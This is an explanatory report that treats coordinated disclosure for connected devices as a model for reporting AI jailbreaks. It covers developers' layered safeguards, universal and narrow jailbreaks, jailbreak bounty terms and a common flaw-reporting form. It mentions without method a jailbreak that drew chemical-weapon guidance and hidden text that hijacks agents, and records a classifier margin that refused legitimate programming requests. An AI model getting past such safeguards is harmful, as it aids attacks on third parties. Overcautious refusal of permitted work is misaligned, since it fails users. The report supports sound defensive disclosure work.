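# Coordinated disclosure and shared vulnerability databases for connected devices as a model for reporting AI jailbreaks and dangerous failures

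## Vulnerability disclosure, connected devices and AI jailbreaks: the background

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a weakness in a product tells the maker first, and the details become public only after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Security researchers and software companies arrived at this practice through decades of argument. Makers of connected devices (physical products with a network connection, such as cameras, routers, locks and insulin pumps) have been adopting it for about ten years. AI developers now receive similar reports of weaknesses.

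Suppose a researcher takes apart a home security camera and discovers that every unit accepts the same hidden password, so anyone who learns it can watch the video. Suppose also that a chatbot user stumbles on a way of wording requests that gets it to help with breaking into computer networks, which it normally refuses to do. Each has found a flaw that the company doesn't know about and that only the company can properly fix. Meanwhile, the camera's owners and anyone whose network an attacker might target are at risk without knowing it. The chatbot's provider runs the model on its own computers and can change it for every user at once, while the camera maker has to write new software and then get it onto devices in people's homes.

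### Silence, publication or coordination

Either finder could keep quiet, publish at once or go to the company. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between finders and makers since 1988, and its *Disclosure Choices* sets out the motives for each option. People who keep quiet hope that no attacker will make the same discovery. Some companies prefer silence because it protects trade secrets or spares them bad press, and they sometimes enforce it with non-disclosure agreements. It is hard to tell how well silence works, because undisclosed weaknesses leave no data.

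Immediate publication, or full disclosure, typically means releasing a description of the flaw along with working attack code, sometimes without telling the maker first. Supporters argue that this lets customers see how serious the problem is, defend themselves and press the maker for a fix, and lets other researchers check the finding. But attackers can also read the report, and the fix may be weeks away.

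Coordinated disclosure lies between total secrecy and instant publication. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC describes it as a process for reducing attackers' advantage while a weakness is being repaired. The people who know about the weakness keep asking what they should do and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither extreme was best for society. CERT/CC practises coordinated disclosure, so it is not a neutral judge, but it concedes that attackers may find a weakness however well everyone else cooperates, and that many weaknesses never lead to an attack.

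CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program by a Cornell graduate student that began to spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988. It infected around 6,000 of some 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024), though both figures are rough estimates. Six weeks later the US military's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced a Computer Emergency Response Team. DARPA reasoned that the network held too many kinds of machine for any one organisation to employ all the necessary experts. The team would put experts in touch with one another during an attack and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

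In those years, much of the detail about weaknesses circulated on closed mailing lists of experts. Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, let anyone read and post. Its founders believed that security improves only when people understand the problems that exist, according to an account from the computing association USENIX (1999). In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay that called publishing such details "information anarchy" and asked researchers to keep them private. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) replied that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict the flow of information, and he saw the dispute as the classic debate between secrecy and full disclosure.

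Researchers had already begun to write rules for themselves. *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, a rejoinder to the company, pointed to RFPolicy, disclosure guidelines that a researcher using the name Rain Forest Puppy had released in June 2000. In February 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a common process for researchers and vendors. It met a tepid reception, which SecurityFocus' *The Realities of Disclosure* attributed to the communities involved being separate and lacking any consensus. A compromise slowly took hold in which the vendor gets some time but the finder still publishes in the end. CERT/CC reports that most vendors and researchers now follow this practice for ordinary computers.

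Two international standards now describe coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers disclosure, meaning how a vendor receives outside reports and tells the public about a weakness. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers handling, the vendor's internal work of checking a report and producing a fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has joined its Japanese and Dutch counterparts in urging suppliers to run disclosure programmes, and some laws now require device makers to publish a disclosure policy.

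Coordination also requires people to know when they are talking about the same weakness, and in the late 1990s they often did not. Christey recalled in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) that one company advertised a security scanner that checked for 400 vulnerabilities and another advertised one that checked for only 200, though both tools looked for about the same number of distinct problems. Christey and David Mann, then colleagues at the non-profit research company MITRE, proposed a shared list at a workshop in January 1999. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to CVE's *History*. It gives each publicly known vulnerability a single identifier that makers, researchers and scanning tools can all use.

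### Why connected devices were a hard case

Many makers of connected devices had deep experience in locks, cars or medical equipment but very little in internet security. With these companies, CERT/CC's staff found themselves repeating decades-old discussions that the software industry had largely settled. They compared the companies' reactions to the stages of grief.

The devices themselves were also hard to fix. CERT/CC's *Other Roles and Variations* explains that the company whose brand is on a device may have had little to do with the hardware or software inside it. Cheap devices may be priced too low to fund staff to write updates or a technical means of delivering them. Some devices stay in use for decades, and researchers keep finding weaknesses in them. Updating a device can require a visit in person, and CERT/CC's *IoT and CVD* mentions equipment that operators could patch only during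 rare service windows. It also describes vendors who could not identify the third-party components in their own products.

The web server Boa is one such component. Its developers discontinued it in 2005, but Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* counted more than 500,000 internet hosts still running it in July 2026. Boa often gets into routers and cameras through a chip maker's software kit, so the brand that sells the device may not know it is there. The owner cannot remove it, because the software on consumer devices usually comes as one sealed, signed package that only the vendor can replace.

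The Mirai botnet brought these weaknesses to public attention in 2016. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines under an attacker's control, and Mirai consisted mainly of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device searched the internet for other devices and tried to log in to them using a list of 62 username and password pairs, most of them factory settings that owners had never changed. Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed the botnet's growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) by monitoring a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for the distinctive traffic that infected devices sent. Because devices change addresses, counting addresses would have inflated the total to 55.4 million, so the researchers counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour.

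Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 during September 2016, peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November and fell to roughly 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Mirai's operators used these devices to flood websites with traffic. An attack on 21 October 2016 disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and as a result disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

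The original Mirai exploited default passwords, a weakness that was already well known. Another report about them would have changed little, because most of the affected products had no way to receive a fix quickly. Owners were also hard to warn, because the devices often had no screen and nothing on the network showed whom they belonged to. Deutsche Telekom's routers were an exception. A later variant attacked them through a flaw in their remote management system, but the company had automatic updates and, as Antonakakis and colleagues note, could repair them quickly with little effort from customers.

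Attackers can still find vulnerable devices. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted the control servers of several botnets, including Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai. Censys found that within four months the number of reported Aisuru servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. That count comes from a public list that anyone can contribute to, so it is better evidence that the number rose than of how much it rose.

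### How developers guard AI models

A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, has few of these problems. It resembles a cloud service, where a finished fix can reach every system within minutes. CERT/CC places cloud services at the opposite end of the scale from connected devices. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is much more like the camera. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. All of these products are hard to examine from outside. CERT/CC describes many devices as black boxes on the network, and AI systems as opaque even to the people who built them.

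Developers protect a deployed model with several layers of safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about restoring a model it had suspended after a US government order. The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests. During a conversation, safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Staff or software later review patterns of use for misuse that the first two layers missed. Anthropic does not expect any one layer to be enough by itself.

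It also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and as a result users had legitimate programming and security requests refused. The margin leaves room for error, because a trick that fools the classifier slightly may get only the harmless requests in the margin through.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks get no further than the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker gains nothing else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviours, so an attacker can reuse it for different tasks. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but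 the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

In device security, CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether written or implied. But a chatbot can fail with no attacker and no security policy involved, for instance by giving a patient dangerous medical advice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting system, therefore uses "flaw" as a wider term. Its definition closely follows CERT/CC's wording but extends the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects, so vulnerabilities and jailbreaks are both flaws. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred.

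A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not any safeguard has failed. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Both products have the capability, and it remains even when a new classifier blocks a jailbreak. A jailbreak may also expose very little dangerous capability. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, but in Anthropic's own tests weaker models found the same ones.

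In the hypothetical chatbot case, the special wording is a jailbreak and the model's ability to break into networks is a dangerous capability. An incident occurs only when somebody uses them, for example against a hospital.

### The steps of a disclosure

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the sequence in ISO/IEC 30111 to what its staff have seen in practice. Applied to the camera and the chatbot, the steps look like this:

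| Step | Who acts | Camera | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finder | A researcher finds the shared password | A user finds the wording that defeats the safeguards |
| Reporting | Finder, or someone on the finder's behalf | The researcher writes to the maker, or to a coordinator if the maker does not answer | The user writes to the provider |
| Validation and prioritisation | Maker, sometimes with a coordinator | Engineers try the password on other units and rank the report against others | Staff repeat the prompts and judge how much harm the answers could do |
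| Remediation | Maker | Engineers write and test new software | Staff train a classifier to block the technique |
| Public awareness | Maker, finder and coordinator | They publish an advisory with a CVE identifier | The provider may publish an account; no common practice exists |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the product | Owners install the update, or the camera fetches it | The provider switches on the new classifier for everyone |

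Some finders work for AI developers, on red teams that probe a system for harmful behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces this practice back through cybersecurity to military war games. For people outside the company, the process often breaks down at the second step. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. The effect is much like that of Bugtraq in the 1990s, but the cause is less a belief in public disclosure than the lack of an obvious place to send reports.

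The order of the last two steps can also be reversed. A camera maker has to announce the flaw while most units are still vulnerable, because owners will not install an update they have never heard of. The provider of a hosted model also operates it, so it can finish the repair before telling anyone. With an open-weight model, the announcement must again come first, because the people who run the copies can't act on a flaw they don't know about.

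## Opening a channel for reports and protecting those who use it

A finder who decides to tell the maker needs somewhere to send the report. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* (2024) describes how testers at the American non-profit found several vulnerabilities in a video doorbell from the Chinese company Eken, but could find no email address or web form for security reports. They wrote to the general support and information addresses instead. Eken replied only after Consumer Reports had published an article about the flaws, and said the emails must have gone to spam. It fixed the doorbell, but later than it could have.

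A company that opens a reporting channel has to tell finders which products and kinds of flaw it wants to hear about (the scope) and when it will reply. It also needs a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and terms on when they may publish what they found. Anthropic covered all of this in the terms of 7 May 2026 for its bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports. It asks for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code, promises to acknowledge them within three business days, and undertakes not to take legal action over research that follows its guidelines. For example, researchers must go no further than they need to prove that a flaw exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a finder who keeps to the terms could wait indefinitely.

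Many companies make their contact for reports easy to find with a security.txt file, a short text file at a standard address on their website. Anthropic's file has a link for reports, a link to the disclosure policy and an expiry date of 31 December 2026.

Someone also has to read the reports, and AI has made that harder. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) explains Google's freeze on that programme and reports that technology companies complain of a flood of poorly researched, AI-generated reports that hide the real vulnerabilities. GitHub, which hosts software projects, responded to a similar flood by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Anthropic's terms require a working demonstration with every submission and let the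 company close theoretical reports from AI tools.

### How many device makers have a channel

The consultancy Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of consumer devices publish a way to report vulnerabilities. Its researchers identify the best-selling connected products in each category at popular retailers around the world, then search the makers' websites for a policy. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth edition, which covers 491 makers.

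| Year | Makers with a way to report vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The dip in 2023 came when Copper Horse greatly enlarged its sample. Newly added makers still lower the figure. Only 16 of the 68 that joined the list in 2025 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the other 423.

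Copper Horse also applies a stricter threshold test, which a maker passes if it has a policy and tells reporters what timelines to expect. In 2025, 136 makers (27.7%) passed, another 63 had a policy without timelines, and 292 had no policy at all.

Europe lagged behind the other large regions until 2024 but now leads slightly. Policies are in place at 46.5% of makers headquartered there, compared with 45.2% in North America and 34.5% in Asia. Asia's share barely changed in a year, while the other two each gained about seven points.

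These percentages count global brands and obscure ones equally. The researchers even found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name, so anyone who discovered a flaw in it would have nobody to report it to. Makers of popular products are more likely to have a policy. When the researchers checked the makers of up to 15 top products at each of several large retailers, 86% of those at UK shops had one, compared with 78% in the United States and 77% in continental Europe.

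Consumer Reports also got a higher figure by looking at well-known brands. It searched for security contacts at 75 makers of popular connected devices and sent each company a questionnaire. Of these companies, 72% had a dedicated contact and 66% had a formal policy. Those without a contact included makers of door locks and garage door openers. One garage door company told researchers to write to its corporate communications address.

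Consumer Reports found no policy at Aqara, Lutron, Trane or Whirlpool in 2024, but Copper Horse lists all four as having one in 2025. Copper Horse still found none at the lock makers Lockly and Level. Three companies told Consumer Reports that its questions had led them to create or improve a policy, so asking seems to have some effect.

### A policy is not a response

Neither count measures what happens to a report after it arrives. HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others, publishes how often its clients meet its recommended response times. When Panesar and colleagues checked, the exercise bike maker Peloton had met them for 11% of reports and the barbecue maker Weber for 33%. The survey counts both companies as successes despite these rates, though some of the reports may have concerned hardware faults that take a long time to investigate.

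Reporting channels also go out of date. Tefal printed the address of its disclosure policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. The security.txt file of Life360, which sells Tile trackers, had expired almost three years earlier.

An organisation can invite reports and still act against someone who sends one. In 2018 a researcher noticed that a recycling app from the City of York Council in England exposed other users' personal data, and reported this through the council's vulnerability programme. The council announced a data breach and reported the researcher to the police. The police found no offence, and the council later called the report well intentioned. Panesar and colleagues think such cases have become rarer.

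### Whether the law raised the numbers

ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard first issued in 2020 for the security of consumer devices, requires manufacturers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy must include contact details and timelines for acknowledging a report and for giving the reporter status updates until the company resolves the issue.

The UK turned this provision into law through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, whose security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers of consumer connectable products on the UK market must publish at least one point of contact and the same information on timing. They must provide these details in English, free of charge and without asking for personal data. Neither the standard nor the law sets a maximum response time or requires a safe harbour, so a maker can comply by publishing a contact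 address and a very slow timetable.

Copper Horse modelled its threshold test on the UK requirements, so the test is a rough measure of the law's effect. The share of makers that passed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, the year the law took effect, and rose from 21% to 28% in 2025. Some new policies mention the Act by name, and others are in the legal compliance section of a website, where researchers are unlikely to look.

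The overall share of makers with any policy is weaker evidence that the law had an effect. It rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, by 4.2 a year over the next two years and by 4.9 in 2025. The jump in 2024 looks dramatic mainly because the larger sample had lowered the 2023 figure. Panesar and colleagues see a continued trend without acceleration, and had expected more.

The retailer checks are hard to interpret as well. The share at American shops rose by 32 percentage points in a year, but the researchers had also capped the number of makers per shop, which cut Walmart's sample from 29 to 15. The UK samples changed much less in size, and the share there still rose from 73% to 86%. Three large UK chains reached 100%, and Amazon UK reached 60%.

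The law therefore probably changed what policies contain and what large British shops stock more than how many makers worldwide have a policy. This is roughly what one would expect, since the law places no duty on a maker that sells nothing in Britain. Things other than law can also lead a company to adopt a policy. In a separate group of 48 companies that sell connected devices to businesses, 44 had one.

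Australia has applied matching rules to devices manufactured since 4 March 2026, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a coordinated disclosure policy from the end of 2027. A draft European standard for the EU law would accept a customer service address for vulnerability reports. Panesar and colleagues object that such addresses have been disastrous for researchers, and the Eken case supports their objection.

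### What AI vendors accept

The broadest count for AI comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). The researchers took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for disclosure policies in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and elsewhere on the web. For the 48 companies whose policies mentioned AI, they split the text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed.

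Researchers found no reporting channel at 36% of the AI vendors they studied. About 40% of the vendors paid for reports, compared with 9% of the device makers in Copper Horse's survey. AI vendors may look better partly because Gartner lists established business products, while Copper Horse includes whatever sells well online. Companies that supply the underlying models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel.

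Companies with a reporting channel did not necessarily want reports about their AI. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws. These vendors readily accepted familiar security problems that involved AI, and unauthorised access to data was eligible in all nine mentions. Jailbreaks were eligible in three of 11 mentions, and harmful or insecure output in ten of 22. The companies' reasons for exclusion included a lack of measurable security impact, results that nobody could reproduce consistently, and the view that the model was behaving as expected.

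Two-thirds of the vendor policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that did not, and 65% gave response times, compared with 31%. But a safe harbour clause may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

The study by Piao and colleagues may miss some companies that accept reports. A company that never mentions AI may still accept a report under its general terms, as the coding tool Cursor has done, and Piao and colleagues could not see the rules of private bounties. Their data also end in August 2025, and developers have changed their terms several times since.

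### Where a jailbreak report can go in 2026

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is a more recent account by people who send such reports. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have a stake in better terms for outside testers. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table combines their account with information from the companies' own pages.

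| Developer | Kind of jailbreak | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with cyberattacks from Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; finder and company coordinate publication |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement; publication only with consent |
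| Anthropic | Other | Email address | Outside the main bounty |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Private bounty with rolling applications | $50,000 reward; confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI | Other | Normally outside the public safety bounty | Case-by-case exceptions |
| Google | All | Feedback tools inside its products | Outside the bounty |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | All | Email address | Outside the bounty |
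| Meta | All | No concrete route | Outside the disclosure programme |

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone can find with a search engine, though a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear, separate fix may still earn a reward. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty from a series of limited campaigns into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that by November the company's main bug bounty paid up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings.

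Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, which in its May 2026 terms invites anyone to email jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them. But the same terms put jailbreaks out of scope and limit the safe harbour to research that follows the policy, so it is unclear whether the sender has any protection.

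Reports sent to a published address may also go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, as told by the sender. It resembles the Eken doorbell case, except that SpaceXAI had told people to use that address. The essay suggests that developers may fear creating a record that could later help someone prove negligence in court, but it has no direct evidence that this explains the silence.

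### Google's case against a jailbreak bounty

Google pays for reports of many AI flaws but deliberately directs jailbreak reports to the feedback tools inside its products. Its AI bounty, launched in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data. The company argues that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" (quoted in SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the feedback tools record details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. The remedy is long-term training of the whole model.

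Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* gave another reason for not paying for jailbreaks. They described a jailbreak as something users do in their own session, whereas the attacks Google pays for affect someone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that a fix must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They also tried the feedback tools. Clicking thumbs-down let them label an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method that produced the answer. A separate form for reporting unlawful content included a warning that Google might take no action.

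Google's argument works well for a single bad answer, where the conversation is the evidence, but less well for a reusable technique, because the safety team needs to know how the technique works and may have questions for the finder. The point about the user's own session also fails when the answer helps that user harm other people. Google could keep jailbreaks out of its bounty and still give finders an unpaid channel with a named team and a promise to reply.

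### Confidentiality agreements

The private bounties, by contrast, bring a finder to the right team but restrict what the finder may say afterwards. For its 2025 biology bounty, OpenAI put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and participants in the current programme must sign one too. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved findings without express consent.

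This differs from practice for devices. Of the 199 device makers with a reporting channel in Copper Horse's survey, 155 follow coordinated disclosure and only six explicitly demand non-disclosure. Consumer Reports advises device makers against NDAs because they deter researchers and prevent them from disclosing the flaw if the company decides not to fix it.

AI developers do have a reason to be stricter. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a search for universal jailbreaks in classifiers that the company had not yet released. Publishing such a finding early could give attackers a working method, and a model's answers about weapons stay dangerous after the company has blocked the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general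 terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions to confidentiality for informing governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw.

Anthropic already does much the same for cyberattacks. It announced a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 when it published its draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. They attribute the difference from the weapons programme to government pressure over Fable 5's cyber abilities, which had led to the model's suspension.

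The subject matter may also explain the secrecy. Defenders can patch software once they know about a weakness, but nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret. The essay has the better argument on the permanent ban, because this danger does not justify stopping people from saying that a jailbreak existed and that the company has fixed it.

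Permission to warn other developers also varies. Anthropic's disclosure programme, which was merged into its bounty in May 2026, asked anyone who found a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each one (Anthropic, 2026). In its bounty terms, Anthropic still promises never to restrict such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the weapons NDA lets participants report a jailbreak to other affected developers. They propose an independent clearinghouse to pass such findings on.

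### Legal protection

Researchers usually own the devices they test at home, but to test a hosted model they must accept the provider's terms, which commonly forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers. The provider can close their accounts, and they may also worry about laws against unauthorised computer access.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues addressed both risks in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers for a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows a disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. Because a developer might favour friendly researchers, they suggested having independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, and letting researchers appeal suspensions.

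Anthropic's May 2026 bounty terms provide part of this protection. The company promises not to take legal action but makes no promise about accounts, and it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. No company can make promises on behalf of a prosecutor or another firm.

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, though an exemption would not have stopped developers from closing researchers' accounts. The Librarian refused on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, who concluded that the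 obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from section 1201.

That leaves most of the protection up to the developers. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, agrees not to take legal action and waives terms of service that would otherwise forbid the testing. On 7 May 2026 the field for this safe harbour in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy was empty.

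## Writing a report that can be checked

A finder who has reached the right team still has to convince it that the flaw exists. The team will usually try to reproduce the flaw, so it needs to know exactly what the finder used and did.

A checkable report on a connected device begins with the exact model and the version of its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Two cameras with the same name may run different firmware, and a recent update may already have removed the flaw. *Report a vulnerability*, the camera maker Dahua's page for people who find flaws, lists both, along with the device's configuration and the steps that reproduce the problem. The configuration matters because some flaws appear only when the owner turns on a particular feature.

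CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Report Form* also includes a question about what an attacker gains that they did not have before. Someone who reports that the owner's password opens the owner's camera has no good answer. Other questions cover how the finder discovered the weakness, whether anyone is already exploiting it and when the finder plans to publish. Few ordinary owners could answer them all. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) usefully advises companies to state the minimum a report must contain and to describe an ideal report separately.

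A report about an AI system needs more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one name can cover several versions and modes, such as extended thinking, and that people reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Each product may add its own instructions and filters, so a flaw in one may be absent from another. The report also needs a date, because a provider can change a hosted model without showing users a new version number.

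### Why the number of attempts matters

The hidden password in the hypothetical camera works every time, but a language model may refuse a request once and answer it in full a minute later. This happens because the software chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation in four small open-weight models. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random starting points at each of four temperatures. Another AI model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, it changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to small differences in how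 graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm crossed Larsen's threshold for instability. The models were small and the requests were not jailbreaks, so the percentages may not hold for a leading model behind safety classifiers, but they are a good reason to distrust the result of a single attempt.

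Suppose the chatbot user from the opening example tries the special wording 20 times and gets past the safeguards 18 times. The observed success rate is 90%, but another 20 attempts might give 16 successes, or 20. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The simplest textbook formula gives a range of 77% to 103%, and no technique can work more than 100% of the time. The Wilson interval avoids this by pulling the estimate towards the middle. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

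(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this comes to 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and nothing changes between them.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
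| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

Twenty attempts are enough to show the provider that the technique works most of the time. The last row is useful after a repair. If the wording now fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 16%.

A genuine screenshot shows only that the model gave that answer at least once. The finder may have made 50 attempts and kept the only one that worked, and the screenshot may leave out the model version or earlier messages that affected the answer. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* accepts screenshots and videos as support for a written description but not as a replacement for one.

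The finder also has to explain what counted as a success, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one group of attempts had a 96.0% success rate when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing.

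Measuring a success rate takes repeated attempts, which can exceed a bounty's limits on testing and put the finder's account at risk. Developers who want success rates should say in their terms how many attempts they allow.

### FLARE-AI, a common form for AI flaws

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a trial of AI flaw reporting at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and had to submit statistically valid reports. An independent panel settled disputes.

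Most permanent reporting forms collect much less. Before designing FLARE-AI, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Only three allow anonymous reports, nine allow publication and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from seven fields, for one of OpenAI's, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI. Most systems collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Only Google and CERT/CC ask whether the finder has already gone public or is about to, although recipients said they need this to decide which reports to handle first.

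Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including AI developers, academics, coordinators and bounty platforms. Finders wanted a short form, because a long one puts people off, and recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Their feedback led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who cannot tell which model they used.

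The resulting form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions come next. Someone reporting dangerous medical advice, for example, can skip the questions about an attacker's methods.

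The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory: a reporter identifier, the AI system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so a report can be anonymous. The steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics that support the claim are also optional. This makes the form quick to complete, but a reporter can leave out the number of attempts, and the provider cannot ask for it if the reporter left no contact details.

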